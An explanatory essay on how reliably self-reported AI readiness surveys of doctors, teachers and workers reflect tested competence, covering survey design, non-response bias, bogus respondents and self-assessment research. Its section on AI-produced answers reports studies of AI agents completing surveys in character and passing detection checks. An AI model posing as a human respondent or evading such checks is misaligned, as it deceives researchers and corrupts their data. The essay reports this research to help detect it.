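# How much weight AI policy can place on practitioners' self-reports of readiness

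## What AI readiness surveys ask and what they are taken to show

In an AI readiness survey, people report their own attitudes to artificial intelligence, their use and knowledge of it, their confidence, or how well prepared they and their workplaces are. Respondents include teachers, doctors, nurses, civil servants, engineers and managers. Professional bodies, polling firms, governments and employers run these surveys and use the results to argue for training budgets, new rules and purchases. Many of the answers are self-ratings, in which people judge their own knowledge or skill, usually on a five- or seven-point scale. Tested competence, by contrast, is what a person shows on questions or tasks that someone can mark right or wrong. Most problems with readiness surveys come from treating self-ratings as test results.

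The Royal College of Physicians, a professional body for doctors in the UK, ran a fairly typical survey in June 2025. It emailed 18,808 members and fellows, and between 541 and 582 of them answered most of the questions on AI. One question was whether the National Health Service (NHS) has the right digital infrastructure for a widespread introduction of AI that will make a difference. Of 548 respondents, 48% strongly disagreed and 20% somewhat disagreed. The college announced the result in January 2026 in *The NHS is fundamentally unprepared for AI* (2026). Those headline words come from Anne Kinderlerer, the doctor who led the college's report, whose sentence began "Physicians think". The headline omitted those two words, though its second half included "7 in 10 doctors say".

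Answers to a question about barriers were reported less accurately. Respondents could tick several "main barriers", and 74% ticked a lack of clinical expertise in AI, while 70% ticked the difficulty of integrating AI tools with other systems such as the electronic patient record (EPR). The college's announcement called integration the leading barrier, although more respondents had ticked expertise. The trade publication Digital Health went further with an article titled *70% of doctors say EPR integration is main barrier to AI adoption*. Respondents did not have to choose a single main barrier, so the survey cannot show how many doctors would have chosen integration.

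### Five kinds of item

Readiness surveys mix five kinds of question, and each kind supports a different claim. The sample items below paraphrase the college's survey and two others. Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026) is a poll of 545 US schoolteachers, and *AI Skills for Life and Work* (Fenton, Bellamy and Radukic, 2026) reports a survey of 1,189 UK adults.

| Kind of item | Sample item | What the percentage supports | What people often conclude |
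|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | Do you support a wide rollout of AI tools in the NHS? | The share of respondents in favour | Staff will take the tools up |
| Reported use | Have you used AI to help with any of your work as a teacher? | The share who recall using it at least once | The share who use it regularly, or well |
| Confidence | How confident do you feel in your ability to use AI tools at work? | The share who feel confident | The share who can use the tools |
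| Self-rated knowledge | Could you explain what AI is in detail, in part, or not at all? | The share who think they could explain it | The group's level of AI literacy |
| Reported workplace practice | Does your school have a formal policy on teachers' use of AI? | The share who believe there is a policy | The share of schools with a policy |

Questions about attitudes cause the least difficulty, because respondents know best what they favour, but the answers are a poor guide to behaviour. In the physicians' survey, 70% were very or somewhat supportive of AI tools across the NHS, yet only 37% used such tools in clinical practice at least monthly, and 16% every day. Some of that gap may come from a lack of tools rather than unwillingness to use them.

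Reported use depends heavily on the time window and the task. Ipsos found that 62% of the teachers had used AI to help with some part of their work. Asked about a normal school week, a little over half of the same teachers reported using it on at least one day for lesson planning and other preparation, and 23% reported using it on at least one day during lessons. The OECD's *Results from TALIS 2024*, which draws on a survey of 280,000 educators in 55 education systems, puts the share of teachers who "are using AI" in Singapore and the United Arab Emirates at around 75%. According to an OECD country note, such figures cover use in teaching during the 12 months before the survey, so a teacher who tried a chatbot once in that period would count.

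Respondents also have to decide what "AI" means, so a survey that doesn't define it combines answers about different things. Fenton and colleagues report that 73% of UK adults had used AI in the past month, but the most common tool was predictive text, at 72%, and only 35% had used generative AI. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) asked 5,119 US adults which technology first came to mind. About three in ten mentioned chatbots, and 8% mentioned robots and science fiction.

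Policymakers already cite surveys of workers' confidence with AI. The UK government's *Free AI training for all*, the January 2026 announcement of a programme to train 10 million workers by 2030, cited research in which "only 21% of UK workers feel confident using AI at work". The quotation is fair because it keeps the word "feel". The figure comes from 591 people in work whom Ipsos surveyed in February and March 2024, almost two years before the announcement. Of the rest, 49% were neither confident nor unconfident, and 25% were unconfident. These answers show that few workers felt confident in early 2024, but they cannot show that workers lacked the skills the programme teaches. Confidence figures also depend on whether they include people who don't use AI. Gottfried and colleagues found that 18% of US adults were extremely or very confident with chatbots, but 51% did not use them, so the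 share among users was more than a third.

Self-rated knowledge is easily mistaken for fact because the survey answers are worded as facts. In the UK survey, 17% chose the answer that they had heard of AI and could explain it in detail. The conclusions state that "AI literacy levels are low" because only one in five could explain it, although the survey did not ask anyone to do so. The true share might be lower, if some of the 17% would have explained it badly, or higher, if a lenient examiner would have passed some of the 63% who claimed a partial explanation.

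Academic scales work in much the same way but are more elaborate. The Artificial Intelligence Literacy Scale consists of 12 statements that respondents rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates* quotes one: "I can use AI applications or products to improve my work efficiency". *Artificial Intelligence Perceptions and Readiness Among Clinical Nurses* adds the ratings into a total between 12 and 84, describes the scale as a measure of "core competencies", and reads a higher total as greater AI literacy. The total is based on how strongly the nurses agreed with mostly favourable descriptions of themselves.

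Questions about workplace practice rely on respondents knowing what their employer does, and some do not. When the Royal College of Physicians asked about access to training in AI tools, 66% said they had none, 6% said they had some and 28% did not know. Ipsos offered teachers a single answer for two situations, that the school had not offered guidance or that the teacher was not sure what the guidance was, and 52% chose it. Later analysis cannot separate the two groups. Gallup reports that 34% of 2,069 US public school teachers "receive no guidance at all" on AI, but strictly this is the share who had not noticed any. Answers about workplace practice are at least the easiest kind to check, since a school either has a written policy or does not.

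Employer surveys can be less direct than practitioners' self-reports, because organisations judge their staff's readiness. According to the summary line of *Workforce readiness declines despite strong AI adoption, report finds* (Tilo, 2026), fewer organisations believe their workforce is ready. That belief could have declined because skills fell, or because the tools became more demanding and managers raised their standards.

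### Validity, rank and level

Validity is how well the evidence supports a particular conclusion drawn from a score, so the same questionnaire can be valid for one purpose and useless for another. A question about confidence may give good evidence that a hospital's nurses feel uneasy about a new tool but poor evidence that they would misuse it.

A survey item can mislead even when people answer it honestly. In *The anatomy of AI implementation skepticism in Polish healthcare*, Garski and Walkowiak (2026) surveyed 330 healthcare staff, who rated "lack of expertise and skilled personnel" the highest of five barriers to AI, at 4.00 out of 5. The researchers then interviewed 13 senior managers. In at least ten of the interviews, the complaint about expertise also included fear of job losses, worry about legal liability for an algorithm's errors, and distrust left over from earlier digital projects.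 Garski and Walkowiak conclude that stated competency gaps are a proxy for distrust of the system. Interviews with 13 managers cannot establish that for the whole sample, because more than half the respondents had other jobs. But they do make it unsafe to read the rating simply as a call for training, and the 74% of British physicians who ticked "lack of clinical expertise" may have had equally mixed reasons.

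Researchers often support a scale by reporting Cronbach's alpha, which measures how strongly answers to the scale's items correlate. In the nursing study it was 0.884, which is high. But alpha cannot distinguish a nurse who overrates herself on all 12 statements from a colleague whose high ratings are accurate, because both answer consistently.

A better check is to give the same people a self-rating and a test, then calculate the correlation between the two. Correlation, written r, measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. It runs from -1 (one falls at a constant rate as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1 (one rises at a constant rate as the other rises). Suppose five clinicians take a test marked out of 100 and estimate their own scores. The last two rows show two possible sets of estimates.

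| | A | B | C | D | E | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 70 | 50 |
| Estimates, first case | 50 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 | 70 |
| Estimates, second case | 40 | 70 | 50 | 30 | 60 | 50 |

In the first case everyone guesses 20 marks too high, and r is 1. A manager who gave two places on a training course to the people with the lowest estimates, A and B, would choose correctly, but an official who published the group's average estimate would be 20 marks too high. In the second case r is 0 and the average estimate is exactly right, so the official's figure would be correct. The manager, however, would send A and D, and D is the second-best of the five.

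A survey can rank people correctly by readiness but give the wrong overall level of readiness for the group, or the reverse. A correlation between self-reported and measured readiness is evidence only about the ranking, so even a high one does not show that 60% of practitioners are ready when 60% say they feel ready.

Level is even harder to judge from real surveys, which rarely ask people to estimate their test marks. The Polish staff rated their AI knowledge at 2.98 out of 5 on average. The 514 German adults in *Objective Measurement of AI Literacy* (Markus, Carolus and Wienrich, 2025) averaged 3.11 on a scale from "poor" to "very good". Neither number can be matched to a definite amount of knowledge without testing at least some of the respondents. Markus and colleagues use an older phrase, the "feeling of knowing", for what such ratings capture.

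### How much of the evidence is self-report

Lintner (2024), in *A systematic review of AI literacy scales*, searched the research literature up to June 2024 and found 16 scales, of which 13 relied on self-report and 3 on performance. The performance tests were for university students, middle school pupils and the general population. The only scale for teachers and the "readiness" scale for medical students both relied on self-report. The 16 scales generally had good evidence that their items were consistent with one another, but few had been checked for whether their content matched what they claimed to measure. Lintner also found the line between self-reported literacy and self-efficacy, a person's belief that they can do something, "heavily blurred", so a published "literacy" score may be closer to a confidence score.

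Researchers have produced several more right-or-wrong tests since then, but *Landscape of AI Literacy Assessments*, a 2026 review of 23 instruments, found that self-report was still the main method. The opinion polls also rely on self-report, and the physicians' survey, the teachers' poll and the UK public survey contain no question that a respondent could get wrong.

Tests of AI knowledge go out of date quickly, and Lintner warns that some items in one of the three will become obsolete as the technology changes. A self-report question such as "how confident do you feel?" does not go out of date in the same way, and asking people is the right way to measure a feeling. As Verí (2026) writes in *Beyond AI Literacy*, "Measurement mode should follow the claim being made." Self-reports can help identify what support people want, who feels unsure, and whether a course changed how people see their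 own ability. They are a weak basis for certifying anyone. In the few studies that Verí pooled, self-ratings of AI literacy had almost no correlation with test scores.

### The order of checks

Anyone acting on a readiness survey can save effort by checking it in a fixed order. The first two checks need only the questionnaire and the methods note, and they are sometimes enough to decide how much weight to give the survey.

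1. Find the exact wording of the question and the answer options, and decide which of the five kinds of item it is.
2. Find out who answered, how the organisers reached them, and how many people they approached.
3. For a self-rating, look for evidence of how closely such ratings follow tested competence, in AI and in fields with a longer record of testing.
4. Ask whether respondents overclaim, that is, profess knowledge they cannot have. Researchers detect this with foils, which are invented terms among the real ones.
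5. Look at calibration, the match between how well people think they perform and how well they do.
6. Compare reported use and reported gains, such as hours saved, with logs or other records.

An attitude item needs only the first two checks. Reported use and reported workplace practice also need the sixth, with the employer's documents as the record for workplace practice. Checks three to five matter most when someone uses confidence or self-rated knowledge as evidence of what people can do.

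## Checking who answered the survey

A readiness percentage describes the people who answered the question, but officials and employers usually want to know about a larger group, such as every nurse in a region. The two groups can differ for several reasons. The organisers' mailing list may leave out part of the larger group (coverage error). Many people on the list will not reply, and those with a strong interest in AI are more likely to reply than others (self-selection). Some people will start the questionnaire but not finish it (drop-out). Collecting more answers in the same way does not fix these problems.

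### The non-response calculation

Suppose a health authority emails a short AI test to all its clinicians and 15% of them complete it. Half of those who reply turn out to be competent. Among the 85% who ignore the email, only 26.5% are competent, but the authority has no way of seeing that. The true share is 0.15 × 50 + 0.85 × 26.5, which is 30%. The authority announces 50%. A short formula gives the size of the error:

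bias = non-response rate × (respondents' figure − non-respondents' figure)

Here that is 0.85 × (50 − 26.5), or about 20 percentage points. The formula works because the true figure is the average of the two groups, weighted by their size.

The number of respondents does not appear in the formula. If the authority had 2,000 clinicians, 300 would reply, and the usual 95% margin of error would be about 6 points either way. With 200,000 clinicians, 30,000 would reply and the margin would shrink to about 0.6 points. The larger survey would look more trustworthy, but its figure would still be 50% and the true figure 30%. A margin of error accounts only for chance variation in random sampling.

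A low response rate does no harm if the people who don't reply resemble those who do. If 48% of the clinicians who didn't reply had been competent, the error would have been under 2 percentage points. But organisers rarely know how much the two groups differ. In the Royal College of Physicians' survey, only 2.9% of the people emailed answered the question about digital infrastructure, and 68% of those who answered disagreed that the NHS was equipped for AI. The share of everyone emailed who disagreed could therefore be anywhere from 2%, if none of the people who didn't answer disagreed, to 99%, if all of them did. Neither extreme is believable, but ruling them out requires a judgement about the people who didn't answer, and the survey contains no evidence on them.

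Response rates need careful reading. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), the technical note for a June 2026 survey of US adults about AI, gives a response rate of 86%, because 3,488 of the 4,069 people sampled from its standing panel took part. It also gives a cumulative rate of 3%, which accounts for everyone who declined to join the panel or later left it. That is about as low as the physicians' rate, but Pew selected people differently. *Monitoring Data Quality in Probability-Based Internet Panels* (Raynes and Marlar, 2026) explains that a random panel is recruited before any particular survey, from a known list on which everyone has a known chance of selection. AI enthusiasts therefore could not volunteer for Pew's survey, and the topic could have put off only the 14% who skipped it. When people are emailed an invitation to a survey about AI, enthusiasts and objectors have more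 reason to reply than everyone else.

### How three recent studies found their respondents

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked technical workers in early 2026 how much AI tools had increased the value of their work. It found them through the code-sharing site GitHub, academic directories, the social network X and its own staff's contacts. This is a convenience sample, made up of people who were easy to reach or chose to take part. About 2% of those METR emailed replied, while its staff and their contacts replied far more often. METR paid about 70% of participants an average of $200 each. It removed 10 of 359 responses for contradictory or impossible answers and analysed the remaining 349. Heavier AI users reported larger gains and METR's own staff reported the smallest, so the typical answer depends partly on how many of each took part. METR warns of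 "significant selection bias".

For *How to Assess AI Literacy*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used a mailing list to invite more than 2,000 serving and trainee schoolteachers in Taiwan, offering a gift card worth about $6.60 for taking part. At most 18% completed the survey, 358 people in all. All of them answered the test questions, but 70 did not complete the self-ratings, and the researchers excluded them from the analysis. That left 288 people, or at most 14% of the teachers invited. Comparing the two groups' test scores would show whether people who avoid rating themselves know less.

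The published description of this sample is inconsistent. Trainees are reported as 27.1% of the full sample of 358, or about 97 people, but 46.5% of the subset of 288, or about 134, which is more than in the full sample. The figures for people who had already studied AI literacy have the same problem, implying about 144 in the full sample and 186 in the subset. A school authority that wants to apply the results to serving teachers therefore cannot tell how many of them the study covers.

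Malone, Callens and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the AI readiness gap*, tested the AI knowledge of staff who treat cancer with radiation. They put the test on a public web page for three months in 2025 and shared the link through professional societies, mailing lists and social media. Nobody knows how many people saw it, so the researchers could not calculate a response rate. Because the test was anonymous, they also could not detect anyone who took it twice.

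The researchers do know who dropped out. Of the 760 people who started, 528 answered all 22 knowledge questions. Oncologists left early most often (41%), followed by radiation therapists (37%) and medical physicists (25%). Physicists scored highest, and their share of these three professions rose from about 60% of those who started to 64% of those who finished, so drop-out raised the overall result a little. When the researchers repeated their main comparisons with everyone who had started, the professions kept the same order. On the opening question, physicists who finished scored 11 percentage points higher than physicists who didn't. The researchers describe their respondents as "an interested workforce" and accept that their figures may modestly overstate what the workforce knows.

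### Careless and bogus answers

Some people finish a questionnaire without reading it properly. *More than just noise* treats this careless responding and the wish to look good as different sources of error. Published estimates of how common careless responding is run from 1% to 50%, according to *A Beta Mixture Model for Careless Respondent Detection*, which is too wide a range to help in judging any one survey. SIOP's *Insufficient Effort Responding to Psychological Assessments* (2025), a guide from the professional society for organisational psychologists, mentions cases in employee surveys where nothing was at stake.

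Careless answers can change a survey's main result. On a five-point confidence scale, someone who ticks at random will choose one of the top two points 40% of the time. If 15% of attentive staff choose one of those points and a tenth of all respondents tick at random, the survey will show about 17.5% of staff as confident. Random answers pull the result toward 40%, so they overstate confidence when few staff have it and understate it when most do.

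The obvious remedies for careless answers are weak. Gallup looks for people who rush, repeat one answer or contradict themselves. It tested two wordings of a request that respondents promise to pay attention, and neither reduced carelessness significantly. Removing the careless respondents improved its data only marginally.

Surveys that anyone can join for a reward attract people who want only the reward. For *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Pew Research Center asked 11,114 US adults from such samples about four things that were almost certainly untrue of them. Of these adults, 10% claimed to have visited the International Space Station, and 18% said yes to at least one of the four questions. The usual checks for speed and repeated answers miss most of these people. Many say yes to everything. Before screening, 7% of respondents answered yes to at least 10 of 15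 unrelated questions, and the share fell to 1% after Pew removed those caught by the trap questions. A readiness survey on a paid platform that asks "have you used AI at work?" will count people who say yes to everything as AI users. According to Pew, random sampling largely keeps bogus respondents out because nobody can sign up for it.

### Answers produced by AI

Respondents can now use AI to answer surveys. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* distinguishes full delegation, where an AI agent completes the survey by itself, from partial mediation, where a person consults a chatbot while answering.

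AI agents can answer surveys and pass most quality checks. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an agent that passed 99.8% of the checks it met in 6,000 trials. Some of those checks set a task that a machine can do and a person can't, so a correct answer indicates a machine.

The 2026 evidence on how many AI agents actually answer surveys is fairly reassuring for most platforms. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* covers 5,200 respondents from 10 platforms. Agents made up 1% or less of respondents on every platform except Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where they made up 11–16%. Differences in quality between human respondents mattered several times more than agents did. Prolific, a company that recruits paid survey participants, funded the study and built its detector. According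 to Retraction Watch, Westwood objects that outsiders cannot check the result because Prolific has not released the detector to them.

Independent researchers have since found a similar ordering. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 checks on 211 people who took the survey in person, and kept the five that people seldom failed and agents often did. At least one of the five was failed by 2.4% of the verified humans, 6% of respondents on Prolific, 9% to 20% on five other platforms and 41% on Mechanical Turk. The rates on the other platforms are higher than Prolific's partly because people who paste in text or look up answers also fail the checks. One agent, specially designed by someone who knew the checks in advance, passed every time. It cost $6.23 per survey when the pay was $1, so the researchers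 doubt that anyone would run it for profit.

That reassurance is weaker for surveys that pay well. The Taiwanese teachers' gift card was worth more than $6.23, and METR's average payment was about 30 times as much. This isn't evidence that agents answered either survey, but organisers who pay well should not rely on the cost of cheating to deter it. The cost is also falling. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) ran three agents on a single computer for the price of the electricity (*Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*).

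One experiment closely resembled a readiness survey. Nine AI agents answered questions about AI, including ratings from 0 to 10 of their own AI expertise, use and trust. No single check reliably caught all nine. Their open-text answers differed clearly from people's, but their ratings did not distinguish them from people. Most readiness surveys consist largely of ratings. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) reports that detectors identify fully generated text but do little better than chance on surveys that an agent completes in character.

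Help from a chatbot is harder to count because a real person is taking the survey. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched ChatGPT histories donated by 408 weekly users to their Prolific records. ChatGPT had helped with 1% of 712,930 submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted ones. In over half of the assisted submissions, workers used it for matters of opinion or personal experience. Where the instructions had visibly banned AI, 60 assisted submissions had a payment decision, and researchers approved all of them.

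The same team also surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers. It asked 504 of them directly whether they had ever used AI on a study, and 11% said they had. For the rest, it used an indirect method that concealed individual answers, and estimated the share at 14%. The records showed that 68% of the 408 had used AI on a study. About 63% of the workers surveyed used ChatGPT weekly, so if the 408 were typical of weekly users, the true share in the survey was at least 43%.

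Prolific is one of the better platforms. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026), a series of small surveys with 250 participants in total, found AI-assisted answers in under 10% of cases on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk. Asking people not to use AI or blocking copy and paste reduced AI use but did not necessarily improve the answers.

Contamination matters more than usual when the survey is about AI. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues asked respondents how ethical it is to use AI to complete surveys. Those who failed the checks rated it 2.47 on average, against 1.04 for those who passed. Mechanical Turk respondents seemed far more tolerant of this than people tested in person, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers removed the suspect answers.

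### What weighting can repair

Organisers often weight their results, counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches known facts about the whole group. Suppose physicists are 60% of a survey's respondents but 20% of the staff. If 70% of the physicists and 30% of the other respondents pass a test, the raw pass rate is 54%, and weighting to match the real mix of staff lowers it to 38%.

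That correction is right only if the physicists who replied resemble those who did not, and the same holds for everyone else. Weighting cannot adjust for enthusiasm about AI, because no employer has a count of its enthusiastic staff. If the health authority's 15% had the same mix of jobs and ages as all its clinicians, weighting on job and age would not change the 50% figure. Weighting also requires reliable totals, which Malone and colleagues would need for a worldwide profession. It makes results less precise when a few respondents represent a large group.

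Weights also assume that people tell the truth about who they are. Pew Research Center warned in a 2022 presentation that this assumption can fail in some subgroups, and its later trap-question study shows how screening and weighting can both fall short. In that survey, respondents' reported votes in the 2024 presidential election were tied after weighting, although Donald Trump had won by about 2 points. When Pew removed the respondents caught by trap questions and weighted again, Kamala Harris led by 3 points. Her supporters were over-represented among the genuine respondents, and bogus respondents who claimed to have voted for Trump had masked this.

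### What the survey report must state

Pew's methodology note fits several of the necessary facts into two paragraphs, so length is no excuse for omitting them. Without the number of people invited, a percentage describes the respondents and nobody else. Before using a readiness survey, look for:

- the group the organisers wanted to describe, and the list, platform or link through which they reached it;
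- how many people they invited, and how many started, finished and answered the question behind the headline (for a standing panel, also the cumulative response rate);
- the dates, the payment and the wording of the invitation, since one that mentions AI draws people who care about AI;
- whether anyone with the link could answer, and whether the same person could answer twice;
- how many responses the organisers removed, under what rule, and how they checked for careless and AI-produced answers;
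- how respondents compare with the whole group in job, seniority and workplace, with the number of people behind each subgroup figure;
- the characteristics used for weighting, where the population totals came from, and the unweighted results.

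## How closely self-ratings follow tested ability in other fields

Even when the right people answer a readiness survey honestly, their self-ratings are evidence of competence only if those who rate themselves highly also do better on a test. Researchers have checked this only a few times for AI (see the next section), but thousands of times in education, medicine, sport and ordinary jobs. Those results give a reasonable idea of what to expect from a newer field.

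Zell and Krizan (2014), in *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?*, combined 22 meta-analyses of studies that compared people's ratings of their own ability with an outside measure, such as a test score, a grade or a supervisor's judgement. The correlations averaged 0.29. The lowest was 0.09, the highest was 0.63, and the other 20 were between 0.15 and 0.39.

Each correlation r can be converted into the chance that, of two people picked at random, the one with the higher self-rating also scores higher on the test. If self-ratings were unrelated to scores, this chance would be 50%. If both measures follow a bell curve, it is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, which is 59% for r = 0.29. The last column of the table gives this chance for each field.

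| Field | Meta-analyses | Average r | Chance that the higher self-rater does better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language competence | 1 | 0.63 | 72% |
| Academic ability | 7 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Intelligence | 1 | 0.33 | 61% |
| Sports ability | 2 | 0.31 | 60% |
| Self-assessed knowledge in education and training | 1 | 0.27 | 59% |
| Skills at work | 6 | 0.26 | 58% |
| Medical skills | 1 | 0.22 | 57% |
| Memory | 1 | 0.15 | 55% |
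| Nonverbal skills, such as judging people from their expressions | 1 | 0.09 | 53% |

The 22nd meta-analysis, by Mabe and West in 1982, pooled 267 correlations from 55 studies across several fields. The average was also 0.29, but the individual results varied widely. *Self-evaluations in adult education and training* (Athanasou, 2005) reports that 88% of them were above zero, so about one in eight showed no relation or a negative one. One small study of self-ratings can therefore give a result far from the average.

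For skills at work, several of those meta-analyses compared self-ratings with supervisors' ratings. Supervisors make mistakes too, so the low correlation could be partly due to their errors. Samples also overlap in 10 of the 22 meta-analyses, so the evidence is somewhat less broad than 22 separate meta-analyses would provide. The type of self-rating made little difference, with an average correlation of 0.30 for questions about self-efficacy and 0.29 for direct ratings of skill or performance. A readiness survey that asks about confidence is therefore probably about as accurate as one that asks about skill.

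Later meta-analyses give a similar picture, except that the language figure has fallen. *A meta-analysis of self-assessment and language performance in language testing and assessment* pooled 67 studies with more than 68,500 participants and found a correlation of 0.466. The earlier 0.63 came from about 2,500 people. Language is still well ahead of the other fields, but the newer figure is safer to quote as the best case. *The capability to align estimated performance with actual performance* gives 0.32 for people's estimates of how they would do or had done on a task, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.29 to 0.35. In sport, Lochbaum, Sherburn and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Self-Confidence and Sport Performance Relationship*, found a small relation between confidence and performance, with correlations of 0.35 in all-male samples and 0.07 in all-female ones. A correlation from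 one workforce may therefore not hold in another, though the difference between male and female athletes can't be assumed to carry over to, say, engineers and nurses.

### What brings self-ratings closer to test results

Self-ratings follow tested ability more closely when the questions are specific. In the seven meta-analyses with data on both specific and broad questions, the average correlation was 0.28 for specific questions and 0.18 for broad ones. Zell and Krizan give the example of basketball. People should rate their free-throw shooting more accurately than their athleticism, because "athletic" leaves them free to think of whichever sports they are good at. Krizan told Iowa State University (2014) that very specific criteria limit this freedom. Most readiness surveys ask broad questions. If a survey asks radiographers how confident they feel using AI at work, one may think of the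 emails she drafts with a chatbot and another of the software that marks suspicious scans.

Feedback probably explains the two extremes in the table. People who speak a foreign language badly find out quickly because others misunderstand them, while people who think they can spot a liar rarely learn whether they were right. Work with AI can resemble either. A programmer soon discovers that AI-written code does not run, but a security flaw in it may go unnoticed for years. A caseworker who accepts a chatbot's summary of a file without noticing that it omits an important fact will probably remember the task as a success. If feedback is the reason, engineers' self-ratings of AI skill should follow their real skill more closely than caseworkers' or managers' do, at least for tasks where mistakes show up quickly.

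The kind of feedback matters too. Pattni, Scaffidi and colleagues (2023), in *Video-based interventions to improve self-assessment accuracy among physicians*, reviewed nine small studies with 240 participants, nearly all trainee doctors. Self-assessments became more accurate in only two of the eight studies where participants watched recordings of their own work, but in three of the four where they watched a model performance or a range of performances from poor to good. People seem to need to know what good work looks like before they can judge their own. Many staff who use AI have never seen an expert do their job with it, so they have little to compare themselves with.

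Self-ratings are also more accurate when the question specifies whom people should compare themselves with. Mabe and West had already recommended such wording when Freund and Kasten (2011), in *How Smart Do You Think You Are?*, found support for it. They pooled 41 studies of intelligence, in which the average correlation between self-estimates and test scores was 0.33. However, Zell and Krizan note that people often ignore the comparison and rate themselves as good or bad. Specifying a comparison group may also work poorly for AI, because staff mostly use a chatbot alone and see little of how well their colleagues use it.

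The evidence for three other conditions is thinner than the averages suggest.

- **Simple tasks.** The average correlation was 0.32 for simple tasks and 0.20 for complex ones, but only two meta-analyses supplied the figures. One found 0.53 for simple tasks. The other found 0.10, which was lower than its own figures for harder tasks.
- **Objective scoring.** The average was 0.30 where studies used only objective measures and 0.22 where they used only subjective ones. Each average comes from four meta-analyses, and the objective group includes the 0.63 for language. Without it, the other three average about 0.19.
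- **Familiar tasks.** The average was 0.32 for familiar tasks and 0.26 for unfamiliar ones, again from two meta-analyses.

There are good theoretical reasons to expect all three to help. If they do, people should find it easier to rate their ability at simple uses of AI, such as shortening an email, than at complex ones, such as deciding whether an AI tool's diagnosis is safe to act on. But governments and hospitals care more about the complex uses. Familiarity is a particular problem with AI because the tools change so often that someone's experience may be with a version that behaved quite differently. Most respondents to the Royal College of Physicians' survey did not report using AI tools in clinical practice even monthly, so they had little recent experience to judge from.

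Evidence is mixed on whether people rate themselves more accurately after taking a test than before it. In the four meta-analyses that Zell and Krizan could use, the average correlation between self-ratings and tested ability was 0.27 before the test and 0.29 after it, and the language meta-analysis also found no significant effect of order. However, the researchers who arrived at 0.32 report that the timing of the estimate did make a difference. Adding a short quiz to a readiness survey is worthwhile for the quiz scores, but it does not dependably improve the self-ratings that follow.

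The workplace study *Assessing Self-Appraisal of Job Performance as an Evaluation Device* was designed to meet the conditions that Mabe and West had identified as favourable. It reports that employees did not inflate their ratings and that their ratings agreed with their supervisors'. Part of that agreement may reflect halo error, where a general impression of someone affects the rating of every separate skill. If an employee and her supervisor both think she is a good worker, they will agree about her spreadsheet skills even if neither has checked them.

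### Self-rated knowledge after training

Employers and governments often judge a training course by asking participants how much they now know. *Self-Assessment of Knowledge* (Sitzmann, Ely and colleagues, 2010) tested this practice with a meta-analysis of education and workplace training. The meta-analysis covered 166 studies and 41,237 learners, of whom 75% were university students, 21% employees and 4% military personnel, according to a commentary of the same title by Armstrong and Fukami.

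Self-rated knowledge correlated moderately with learning as measured by tests, and more strongly with motivation and satisfaction with the course. Self-ratings matched test results better when learners practised rating themselves and received feedback on their accuracy, but even then the ratings followed motivation more closely than learning. They also matched better when learners were asked how much they knew rather than how much they had gained. This is a problem for evaluating AI training, because the obvious question, "how much has this course improved your AI skills?", asks about gains.

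Evaluators still often misread self-ratings. Nearly a third of the evaluation studies that Sitzmann and colleagues examined treated self-rated knowledge as evidence of learning. Suppose a health service offers its staff two AI courses. One is entertaining and flattering. The other has staff check AI-written discharge letters against the patient's notes and shows them how many errors they missed. Staff could easily leave the second course knowing more but rating their knowledge lower. Armstrong and Fukami suggest that effective learning might even correlate negatively with self-ratings, because learning is often uncomfortable. The meta-analysis does not support that stronger claim, since it found a positive overall correlation between self-ratings and learning.

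In large training programmes, such as the UK government's, a rise in self-rated knowledge after a course mainly shows that people liked it and feel more motivated. This is useful to know because motivated people may keep learning, but programmes need to test people before and after a course to find out whether they learned anything.

### Physicians

Medicine is a useful comparison for AI readiness because doctors are highly trained, often take exams, and in many places must choose their own continuing education. Davis, Mazmanian and colleagues (2006), in *Accuracy of Physician Self-assessment Compared With Observed Measures of Competence*, looked for every study up to July 2006 that compared the self-ratings of practising or trainee doctors, or similar professionals, with an outside measure. The 17 studies that met their criteria contained 20 comparisons. Of these, 13 showed little, no or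 an inverse relation, and 7 showed a positive one.

Some individual studies asked for self-ratings that closely resemble questions on AI readiness surveys. In one, 50 Australian general practitioners rated their ability to explain terms from evidence-based medicine and then explained them to an interviewer who did not know the ratings. Their explanations rarely matched the ratings and never exceeded them. The UK public survey that asked adults whether they could explain AI did not include such an interview. In another study, 93 US doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants rated their confidence in giving knee injections and then injected a model knee. Those who were more confident tended to do worse (r = -0.25). A course improved the match between confidence and skill, but overconfidence persisted.

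In a third study, seventeen British general practitioners with extra training in children's palliative care said what they needed to learn and kept diaries that researchers used to identify their unmet needs. The doctors recognised their gaps in biomedical knowledge but missed 8 of the 11 most important needs, which concerned ethics, coping, communication and teamwork. The sample is tiny, but an employer who asks staff what AI training they want could get a similarly lopsided list, with many requests for help with prompts and few for help telling a patient that an algorithm was wrong.

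The count of 13 out of 20 is closer than it looks to the average of 0.22 for medical skills in the table, which comes from medical students. Davis and colleagues counted comparisons instead of averaging them because the studies measured such different things, and a small study can easily miss a weak relation. Among 67 New Zealand general practitioners, the correlations between self-rated knowledge and test scores were between 0.19 and 0.21, almost identical to the students' average. But with 67 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.24 to be statistically significant, so Davis and colleagues put the comparison in the "little or no relation" group.

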